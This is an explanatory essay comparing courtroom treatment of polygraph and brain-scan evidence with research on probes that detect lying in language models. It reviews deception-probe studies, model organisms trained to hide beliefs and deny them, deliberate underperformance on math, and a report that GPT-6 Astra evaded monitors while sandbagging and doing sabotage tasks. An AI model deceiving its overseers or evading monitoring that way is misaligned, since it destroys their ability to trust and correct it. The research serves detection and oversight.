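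The judge who heard the evidence accepted that researchers had tested the method and published their results in peer-reviewed journals. But nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. Semrau was in his sixties, older than the people in the studies, and the questions concerned things he had done years earlier. Laken conceded that he could judge only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The judge recommended excluding the scans, and a jury later convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. The federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012, partly because the prosecution had not known about the test beforehand, so Semrau had risked nothing by taking it.

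In the same year, a Maryland court considered an fMRI scan of Gary Smith, a former Army Ranger facing a second trial over the fatal shooting of his roommate. Smith said his roommate had killed himself. The company No Lie MRI scanned Smith and reported that he was truthful when he denied the killing. The judge heard experts from both sides and excluded the scan because scientists did not generally accept fMRI as a way of detecting lies.

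In the Tennessee and Maryland cases, the courts rejected the evidence mainly because they doubted the science. Those doubts were well founded, since researchers still could not tell how much of the signal came from lying itself. The courts did not decide how to treat evidence from a scanner with a known, low error rate.

### India and compelled testing

An Indian court, by contrast, accepted brain-test evidence in 2008. Aditi Sharma, a student in Pune, was accused of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. She agreed to sit silently with electrodes on her scalp while listening to statements such as "I bought arsenic". The software's developers claimed that it could distinguish the memory of doing something from merely having heard about it. The judge treated the result as evidence that Sharma had "experiential knowledge" of the murder, and sentenced her to life in prison. The conviction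 also rested on other evidence. No independent group had published a validation of the method. The Bombay High Court later released Sharma on bail while she appealed.

Two years later, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India ruled on the polygraph, brain tests like Sharma's, and questioning under the influence of a drug. The court held that the police may not force any of these on a person, because this would violate the constitutional rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. A lie-detection test uses the body's responses to find out what is in a suspect's mind, and the court thought that this amounted to making him testify. The police may still take his fingerprints by force, because fingerprints reveal nothing about what he knows.

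The court allowed voluntary tests with safeguards but did not allow their results as evidence, because people don't consciously control their responses during the test. However, the police may use evidence that a voluntary test leads them to. If a suspect reveals where he hid a knife, for instance, a court can consider the knife.

American law is broadly similar, though most American cases concern people who wanted their tests admitted. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed the police to take a driver's blood without his consent, but remarked that lie-detector tests may draw out responses that are essentially testimony. Simpson thought the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination appeared to rule out compelled brain scans of criminal defendants. He considered it unresolved whether a scan would also be a Fourth Amendment search.

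### What a better instrument would change

If independent trials with real suspects confirmed that a lie detector was wrong only once in 10,000 tests, courts could no longer object that the test is unreliable. They would also worry much less about side arguments, since lawyers would have less to dispute about each test, though they could still argue about whether the examiner had followed the procedure.

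Thomas raised two concerns about the jury, and a more accurate instrument would ease only the first. He feared that jurors would give an examiner's opinion too much weight, but great weight would be appropriate if the instrument were nearly perfect. He also thought that deciding whom to believe was a core function of the jury. Someone who values that function for its own sake, perhaps because it lets ordinary citizens stand between the state and the accused, would have more reason to object as the instrument improved, because jurors might simply accept its result. Kennedy and Stevens would probably not share this objection, since they thought that jurors could hear an expert's opinion and still make up their own minds.

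Jurors would still be needed even with a perfect lie detector. Simpson mentions a malpractice lawsuit in which a patient accused her former therapist of sexual abuse. Both took polygraph tests and passed. Other evidence suggested that the patient was suffering from a delusion, so she may have sincerely believed her accusation. If so, a perfect lie detector would also have passed them both, and a jury would still have had to decide what had happened.

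The National Research Council suggests that courts might worry less about one form of test, the concealed information test, which shows only that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. Jurors would have to decide whether there was an innocent explanation for this, as with a fingerprint at the scene.

The objection based on the examinee's rights would remain if the tests became more accurate, and would probably become more pressing. The police have little reason to force a suspect to take an unreliable test, and refusing it does him little harm. If a test could really reveal what he knew, the police would have a much stronger reason to force him, and he would have no way to keep silent. This objection mostly does not apply when the suspect takes the test willingly, as Scheffer and Semrau did. But jurors might draw conclusions from a refusal if they knew that innocent people always passed.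 Rule 707 prevented this in military trials by also excluding any mention of a refusal.

### Why agencies may use what courts refuse

Scheffer's lawyers argued that the government must think the polygraph reliable because it used the test so often. Stevens noted that the Defense Department had given more than 400,000 polygraph examinations between 1981 and 1997. But the Supreme Court's oral argument transcript in *United States v. Edward G. Scheffer* shows that the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, cited "inherent doubts" about the test's reliability. Even Kennedy, who voted for the government, saw "much inconsistency" in its position.

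Thomas replied that the government used the polygraph mainly to screen personnel, and to a lesser extent in investigations, but not to prove guilt at trial. He thought these uses differed in character and had less severe consequences. A criminal court must decide whether someone did a particular thing, and must acquit if there is reasonable doubt, whereas an agency granting a clearance has to judge a future risk. Under the US clearance guidelines, officials must resolve doubts in favour of national security, roughly the opposite of the criminal rule. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a security clearance, so an agency may lawfully turn someone away on evidence that could never support a conviction.

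This explains why an agency may act on weak evidence, but it doesn't make a failed polygraph test informative. Because spies are so rare, a failed test is weaker evidence in vetting, where the government uses the polygraph most, than it would be against a typical criminal defendant. Vetting can also have serious consequences. The CIA officers with unresolved tests had their careers stalled for years.

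A better justification is that agencies and courts want different things from the test. The National Research Council says that courts "do not need lie detectors", because they have juries. Security agencies have no jury, and they may not care whether the polygraph works by detecting lies or by persuading people to confess. A court that admits a polygraph chart as evidence has to care, because the chart doesn't show that someone lied if the test works only by persuading people to confess.

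American courts often admit a voluntary confession made during or after a polygraph examination, even if they exclude the chart. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), a soldier accused of rape asked for a polygraph test. Afterward, the examiner told him that there had been some deceit and asked if he could explain why his answers were bothering him. The soldier then admitted having sex with the woman but said that she had consented. The Supreme Court held that the examiner did not have to warn the soldier about his rights again before asking, and the conviction stood.

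## How can a language model's internals be read for signs of lying?

Unlike a polygraph examiner, someone with a language model's weights can read all of its activations, but they still have to work out which ones, if any, indicate a lie. Researchers usually do this by training a probe.

### Building a probe

The simplest kind is a linear probe. Researchers first collect responses they know to be honest or dishonest, for example by telling a model to answer some trivia questions truthfully and others falsely. They run each response through the model and record the activations at one layer. The model computes a separate list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers must also choose which tokens to use. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses the last token of the response, when the model has already given its honest or dishonest answer. Other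 researchers average over many tokens. Either way, each response yields one list of numbers, *h*.

The probe has a list of weights, *w*, with one weight for each number in *h*, and a constant, *b*. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results as the brain-scan classifier did with voxels, and then adds the constant. A standard formula, written σ, converts this score into an estimated chance of a lie:

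σ(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), where score = w · h + b

A score of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0.

A computer fits the weights by adjusting them step by step to make the probe's errors on the examples as small as possible. *Telling FIBS* uses a common measure of error, the logistic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−score)) for a lie and log(1 + e^(score)) for an honest response. A lie that scores 2 adds about 0.13 to the total, while a lie that scores −2 adds about 2.13, so confident mistakes add the most. Fitting changes only the probe's weights, not the language model.

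Suppose a model had only two activations, and researchers had recorded them for three honest responses and three lies. To keep the arithmetic simple, they could calculate the weights from the average activations instead of fitting them. The activations average (1, 3) for the honest responses and (3, 1) for the lies. Subtracting the honest average from the lie average gives (2, −2), and halving that gives w = (1, −1). With b = 0, the score is the first activation minus the second.

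| Response | Activations *h* | Score | Estimated chance of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 3) | −3 | 0.05 |
| Honest | (2, 4) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Honest | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Lie | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Lie | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lie | (5, 2) | 3 | 0.95 |

Neither activation would be enough by itself to tell a lie from an honest response, because the first can be 1 in either and the second can be 2 in either. The probe separates lies from honest responses by combining the two activations.

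The researchers then set a threshold by running the probe on ordinary text, such as replies to everyday requests, which they assume to be honest. For a false positive rate of 1 percent, they choose the score that only 1 percent of these replies exceed. If that score is 1.5, the probe will flag two of the three lies but miss the one that scored 1, even though the table gives it a 73 percent chance of being a lie.

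The 73 percent figure applies only when half the responses are lies, as in the examples. Lies are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a developer monitoring such use needs a strict threshold.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on new cases. A response with activations (4, 1) scores 3, so the probe flags it. One with (2, 3) scores −1 and passes. This test is essential because real activation lists contain thousands of numbers, each with its own weight. With that many weights and only a few hundred examples, a computer can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

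### The search for truth inside a model

The earliest of these probes were designed to detect truth rather than lying. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to detect truth without using labels for which answers were right. They were worried about questions people can't check, since a model trained to win people's approval might give answers that merely look true.

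They relied on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they recorded the model's activations once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the average activations for each answer, so that the probe couldn't simply recognise the word. They then looked for weights that would give the two versions probabilities, *p* and *q*, with the smallest possible value of:

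(p − (1 − q))² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 produce 0.25.

On average the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. Another test used a prompt full of wrong answers to try to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 80 percent, so the model's activations still contained information about the correct answers that was missing from its output.

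However, any other feature that always differs between the two versions would satisfy the formula equally well. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. The method also doesn't reveal which side of the divide is "true", so Burns and colleagues calculated their accuracy figures using whichever labelling scored better.

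Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. They wrote or collected 6,084 labelled sentences on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34. They fed these to two models that compute 4,096 activations per layer for each token. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and it was right between 71 and 83 percent of the time on average, depending on the model. When they showed one of the models a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether a sentence was true, it did little better than guessing.

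The researchers supplied the sentences and the classifier judged whether they were true, so the experiment didn't require any model to lie, despite the paper's title. Azaria and Mitchell describe how a model can write something false without any apparent plan to. It produces one word at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it has few truthful ways to finish. GPT-4 finished incorrectly with "dwarf planet in our solar system". A detector of false statements could usefully flag that mistake, even though it isn't a lie.

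Other researchers soon found that these classifiers failed on sentences containing the word "not". The classifiers may have been responding to how well the words go together. "Paris" goes with "France" in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to separate truth from features that merely correlate with it, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, along with negated versions. In the larger models they studied, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers was more than 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. A feature specific to numbers is unlikely to have produced that result. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the negated statements.

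They also changed the activations directly, by calculating the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, as in the worked example above, and adding it while a model was judging a false statement. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats the false statement like a true one, the best result for a medium-sized model was 0.85. The reverse change, from true to false, reached 0.97. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it judges statements. It isn't conclusive, because a direction based only on likely and unlikely text also had a considerable effect (0.70 and 0.54), perhaps because likely statements in that test were usually true.

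Marks and Tegmark found evidence that some models represent whether a statement is true, but they used only uncontroversial facts, so they couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". They also deliberately left deception out. A lie detector has to establish not only what the model represents as true or false, but also that it is asserting something it represents as false.

### The 2025 deception probe and its threshold

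In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe to detect deception, often called the Apollo probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. In both cases they supplied the same sentence as the model's response, such as a statement about the blue whale. They then trained a linear probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations.

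Natarajan and colleagues left out the last five tokens of each sentence. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" contains nothing false yet, and its words are the same whether or not the model has been told to pretend to be deceptive. The probe therefore can't rely on the wording or on whether the statement is true, and they conclude that it detects an intention to deceive. But a model told to pretend to be deceptive is also playing a part, and later tests found that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play.

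Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on much richer cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The accuracy index ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe judges a response by the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should have been the average that only 1 percent of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and used the score that 1 percent of those tokens exceed. With the corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies on a role-playing dataset, down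 from 96 percent.

Fewer lies scored above the corrected threshold, so it must have been higher than the original, which means the original flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses. Short responses could cause this. Suppose 97 ordinary responses have 100 tokens each and low scores, while three have 10 tokens each and high scores. The three short responses contain only 0.3 percent of the tokens, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens, but they are 3 percent of the responses and would all be false alarms.

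The correction doesn't change the accuracy index, because the probe's scores are the same. In use, however, the probe would miss about 27 lies in 100 instead of 4. If a developer checked a million responses, 100 of them lies, a probe with the corrected figures would flag about 73 lies and 10,000 honest responses.

A probe can have an excellent index and still miss most lies at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested one on records of AI agents that sometimes falsified their work. The index was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral steps, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe was therefore detecting one model's response to another model's deception, not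 the internal state of the model that lied.

### How much depends on the training examples

Small changes in how researchers train a probe can alter what it detects. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual sentences, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7 percent.

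The probe trained with the standard instructions detected lies almost perfectly when a model had simply been told to lie. When models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, its index was 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the index to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results, which a developer facing an unknown kind of lie couldn't do.

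An index far below 0.5 can be misleading too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* considers a probe trained only on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the required answer, so the probe may have learned to detect either. Suppose researchers then instruct the model to give the wrong answer to questions with two options. A probe that tracks the required answer will always favour the false one, so its index as a truth detector will be 0. The same scores would give an index of 1 for detecting the required answer, so the 0 need not mean that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

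Results for small models depend heavily on the test. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. Their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and over 90 percent on a version trained to reason. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, using a different dataset, reports an index of 0.999 for a model with only 1 billion. A classifier that used only the words did far worse on that dataset, so the probe was using information in the activations that word counts didn't provide.

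Boxo and colleagues also removed from the activations the direction their probe had found, then trained another probe on what was left. In the larger models they could repeat this dozens of times before accuracy fell to chance, so there may be no single place in a model where a developer can check for deception.

### Asking "did you lie?"

A developer can also question the model about what it has just said and read its activations as it replies. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe for this purpose. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked which country a famous city is in, keeping only questions whose answers the model knew. They then asked, "did you lie in the last message?", and recorded the activations at the word "yes" or "no". They discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed.

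If asked whether it lied, an honest model answers "no", and so does a model that keeps up its lie, so the probe can't distinguish them by that answer alone. It has to find some other difference in the activations, as a polygraph examiner looks for a difference between two people who both deny a theft.

The wording of the question made little difference. Asking whether the model had lied gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 across the models tested, and asking whether it had been honest or truthful gave 0.79.

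### Prompted lies in 31 models

An earlier team had found that probes like Apollo did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which raised the possibility that more capable models would be harder to read. To test this, Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on 31 models whose weights are public, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that used pressure, role-play or direct instruction to encourage lying. Half the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

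Two of the detectors were the Apollo and "did you lie?" probes. The third checked for a pattern in how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" on 50 unrelated questions asked after each response. The fourth was another language model, which judged the response after reading the chain of thought but not the instruction to lie.

All four did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. A selection of the models shows both the trend and its exceptions. The capability scores come from the company Artificial Analysis, and the other figures are balanced accuracy.

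| Model | Capability score | Apollo probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions | Judge reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Cooney and colleagues suggest that more capable models may represent their own honesty in a form that is easier to read. The trend could also arise partly because more capable models more consistently follow instructions to lie, which would give researchers cleaner examples. In Boxo and colleagues' experiment, an evaluator classed 66.5 percent of the smallest model's supposedly deceptive arguments as deceptive, and 79.2 percent of the largest model's.

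The judge that read the chain of thought beat both probes on most of the models, but it was close to guessing on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Nobody had asked the models to hide their lies in their reasoning, so the judge's job was easier than it would be with a model trying to evade it. Still, the result means that access to the activations hasn't made the written evidence redundant.

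The models told these lies on instruction, as the volunteers did in the brain-scan experiments. Some of the role-play prompts may have led a model to adopt the false belief instead of lying about it. The probes did much worse on models trained to deceive.

### What access to a model permits

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies neural networks, argues that his work is much easier than a neuroscientist's. Several of his reasons also apply to lie detection.

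Researchers can record every activation in a language model, without measurement noise, on as many inputs as they like. Natarajan and colleagues could therefore compare 2,000 probes, whereas a polygraph examiner is limited to a few sensors. Because a linear probe needs only one multiplication per activation, a developer could also check every response a model gives, while a security agency tests an employee once every few years at most.

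A developer can also replay a conversation exactly. If someone finds a suspicious answer months later, the developer can run the stored text through the same weights, recover the activations and apply a detector that didn't exist at the time. Human examiners can only test the person again. When Lorne Semrau passed his repeat brain scan, nobody could tell whether the shorter questions, rest or practice had changed the result. With a model, researchers can change the questions and keep everything else the same.

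Controlled changes to a model's activations can help show what causes its answer. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced some of its activations, one position at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto, and recorded how far the answer moved from "false" towards "true". This showed which activations affected the judgment. A brain scan can show which regions are active when someone lies, but not whether that activity helped produce the lie.

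Researchers can make a nearly perfect comparison between honesty and lying by telling one copy of a model to answer a question honestly and an identical copy to lie. A developer can also ask a copy whether it lied without disturbing the original conversation. Separate teams can examine the same model and check each other's work. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error because the code was public, whereas the National Research Council never got enough detail to check the Johns Hopkins program for scoring polygraph charts.

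These advantages require access to the model's weights. A customer who uses a company's model over the internet normally sees only the text it produces and must rely on the company to examine the model's internals.

Even complete access to a model's internals helps only if the model does something consistently different when it lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a program that stores a language model's answers to a huge number of questions and looks them up. The program would give the same false answers as the original model, but it would work the same way internally for every answer, so a probe would find no sign of lying. Real language models aren't lookup tables, and the results on prompted lies suggest that many of them have usable signals, but researchers have to establish this separately for each kind of lie they want to catch.

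## Do these readings hold up on models trained to deceive?

Researchers can easily study a model that lies because a prompt tells it to, but developers worry more about one that acquires a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. Cooney and colleagues tested their detectors on models trained to deceive, and the detectors that had caught instructed lies did much worse. A larger probe, reported later in 2026, did far better in a similar test. Both results depend on knowing what the models believed, which is hard to establish.

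### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a known flaw. They made them from two versions of Qwen, a family of models with public weights. One type, described earlier, assumes that its user is a woman and denies doing so. Another makes mathematical mistakes on purpose when the question is in English. Others invent academic citations, steer users away from meat recipes, or promote themselves over rival models.

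To make each model, the team wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and what to say if asked about it. A model answered about 2,000 questions while following the instructions, and a second model tidied up the answers. The team then trained the first model on these answers with the instructions removed, so that it would behave the same way without being told to. The resulting models discuss the behaviour openly in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

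The detectors had to tell false denials from true ones. For example, the first model falsely says no when a user asks whether it knows their sex, but gives much the same answer truthfully when asked about their hair colour. The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Accuracy index, instructed lies | Accuracy index, trained lies |
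|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Two of the detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, close to guessing. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers on the Apollo probe, which had an index of 0.75. But the team had set the threshold on ordinary text, as a developer would have to, and at that threshold the probe barely separated lies from honest answers.

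The team also tested whether the training or the type of lie caused the poor results. They took a Qwen model that hadn't been trained to deceive and instructed it in a prompt to assume the user's sex and hide it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than guessing, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that the training weakened it.

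The detectors may also have been too simple, since each of the two probes reads a single layer. For *Telling FIBS*, researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI collected 163,016 labelled conversations of 28 kinds and used them to train several probes, including a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They then compared two model organisms that deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. With the chain of thought removed, the two models' conversations had the same structure, but the probe distinguished them with an accuracy index of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

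The activations in that test clearly contained a usable signal, so the low scores in the table probably reflect the limits of those detectors more than the limits of probes in general. The FAR.AI team also reports detecting lies about politically sensitive topics by well-known open-weight models that weren't built to test lie detectors. But the training conversations were mostly artificial, and only 5.5 percent of them contained any reasoning. A detector that recognises one kind of denial may not recognise other lies.

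### Reading the chain of thought

The fourth detector in Cooney and colleagues' test, the judge that read the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, far above the other three. This was partly because the team had discarded training examples in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so the finished models tended to include such signs in the reasoning that the judge read.

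A model that left its lies out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch this way. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's chain of thought is less "monitorable" than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes went unnoticed while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning in innocent-looking text.

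OpenAI said that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But in a passage of the model's safety report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that monitorability also fell on its standard evaluations. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, but a low count of violations is less reassuring if the model has also become better at keeping them out of its reasoning. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

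The trend may continue. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped transformers", a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Probes are an obvious candidate if researchers can show what the probes detect.

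### Was the model lying at all?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, uses two examples to explain why a false statement from a model is so hard to label. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, while a poker player who bluffs is trying to make her opponent believe something.

Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It may know the right answer and want to mislead her, like the poker player. More probably, it has learned an automatic response to the name, like the opossum. Training may even have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice is asking. Alice would see the same wrong answer in all three cases, but the model would be lying only if it still believed the right answer.

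People can test whether an animal is deceiving them by varying the circumstances. If a dog whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, its owner can act sceptical and see whether it changes tactics, which would suggest that it only wants to play. Researchers can also vary a model's prompt, but the new prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and his co-authors told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen and found it very hard to talk the model out of this. They concluded that the prompt had changed its belief about itself, and if so, it was sincere when it called itself Qwen.

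They based that experiment on part of *Liars' Bench*, a set of test cases that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It covers six kinds of scenario, in which models are either instructed or trained to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one in which a user asks whether a statement is true. The model is counted as lying if it was instructed to deceive and gets wrong something it normally gets right. In another, the "convincing game", the model claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

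Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes and the unrelated-questions method had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Yet Natarajan and colleagues measured an accuracy index of 0.984 for the standard Apollo probe on the convincing game. The detectors may work on only some kinds of lie. But if a prompt can change a model's belief about its own identity, as Smith and colleagues think, some of the "lies" in the convincing game may be sincere, and a high score there would not show that the probe detects lying.

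Other labels in the benchmark are doubtful for simpler reasons. In one scenario, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a weapon, and the benchmark labels a wrong answer a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check the answer key for one set of these examples. Its answers differed from the key in 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest answers. Even where the key is right, the model may not be trying to fool anyone. In an earlier version of this scenario, a Gemma model often gave the wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan.

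### Proving a contrary belief

Researchers can label a false statement as a lie only after showing that the model believes otherwise. But a lie detector is supposed to find out what a model believes when it says something different. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a form of circularity. Anyone building a test must therefore use lies that the model reveals somewhere, whether in its chain of thought or in another conversation.

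Field studies of the polygraph that rely on confessions leave out guilty people who pass and never confess. Tests of lie detectors on models have a similar gap, because a model that never reveals its real belief can't be used as a confirmed example of lying. A detector could do well on every confirmed lie and still miss the ones developers most need to catch.

To strengthen their evidence of belief, Cooney and colleagues tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. Tasks for the models that assumed the user's sex included translating sentences whose grammar depended on it. One version of Qwen used the intended assumption in 60 percent of cases and the other in 78 percent. The mathematics model reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new problems, including a puzzle presented as a job interview at a hedge fund. A model might answer some of these questions acceptably without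 using its hidden belief, so even a firmly held belief wouldn't produce 100 percent.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For three families, the creators had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The creators of one family said their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming. A probe that finds no sign of lying in such a model may be right.

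A model's confession doesn't prove what it believes either. Cooney and colleagues asked a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with no secret training 22 yes-or-no questions about its objectives. It falsely confessed on four of them, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. Many earlier model organisms are built on this same model, so their confessions could easily be false too.

### Fiction and role-play

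Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard Apollo probe flagged many innocent examples in which a model was writing fiction. In another test, a model played a spokesperson for an aircraft maker and was instructed to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether the company had known about a software problem, the model answered truthfully, but the probe scored the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on examples of outright lying did not flag it. The team suspects that the standard probe reacts when a model says something its role discourages, even if the statement is true.

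von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked at the opposite error. They asked three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses, counting the truthful ones that the same models gave as ordinary assistants. They tested eight earlier probes on these responses, and many of the probes failed to separate the characters' false claims from the true answers. The probes did particularly badly when the true answers also appeared after the instruction to play the character. In that test, a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the instruction.

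The two teams disagree about whether a probe should flag role-play. Natarajan and colleagues count it as a mistake when a probe flags harmless fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues think a probe should flag the false claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther, because they define a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that the reader sees the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. But a user who asked the model to play a flat-earther isn't deceived, and the model may not be asserting anything. When Smith and his co-authors had Gemini play a secret agent lying to the president, it added stage directions about its own posture, as if it were writing a story.

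A developer therefore has to decide whether role-played falsehoods count as lies before anyone can calculate a probe's error rates. If a probe flagged a model playing a flat-earther, one company could count that as a correct detection and another as a false alarm, even with the same scores and threshold.

### Ten lies in 10,000 responses

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 responses and 10 of them are lies, the same proportion as the spies in the polygraph example. The table shows what three detectors would flag. The first has the Apollo probe's corrected sensitivity on a role-playing dataset. The second has that probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies, 0.52, which means its sensitivity is 5 percent if it still flags only 1 percent of honest responses. The third has the FAR.AI probe's rates on denials of a hidden goal.

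| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Lies flagged | Honest responses flagged | Lies as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, role-playing dataset | 73.2% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| Balanced accuracy of 0.52 | 5% | 1% | 0 or 1 | 100 | 0.5% |
| FAR.AI probe, hidden-goal denials | 94% | 3% | 9 | 300 | 3% |

The first detector catches about 7 of the 10 lies but also flags 100 honest responses. The FAR.AI probe catches more lies, but it flags three times as many honest responses, so lies make up a smaller share of what it flags. A developer could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more lies.

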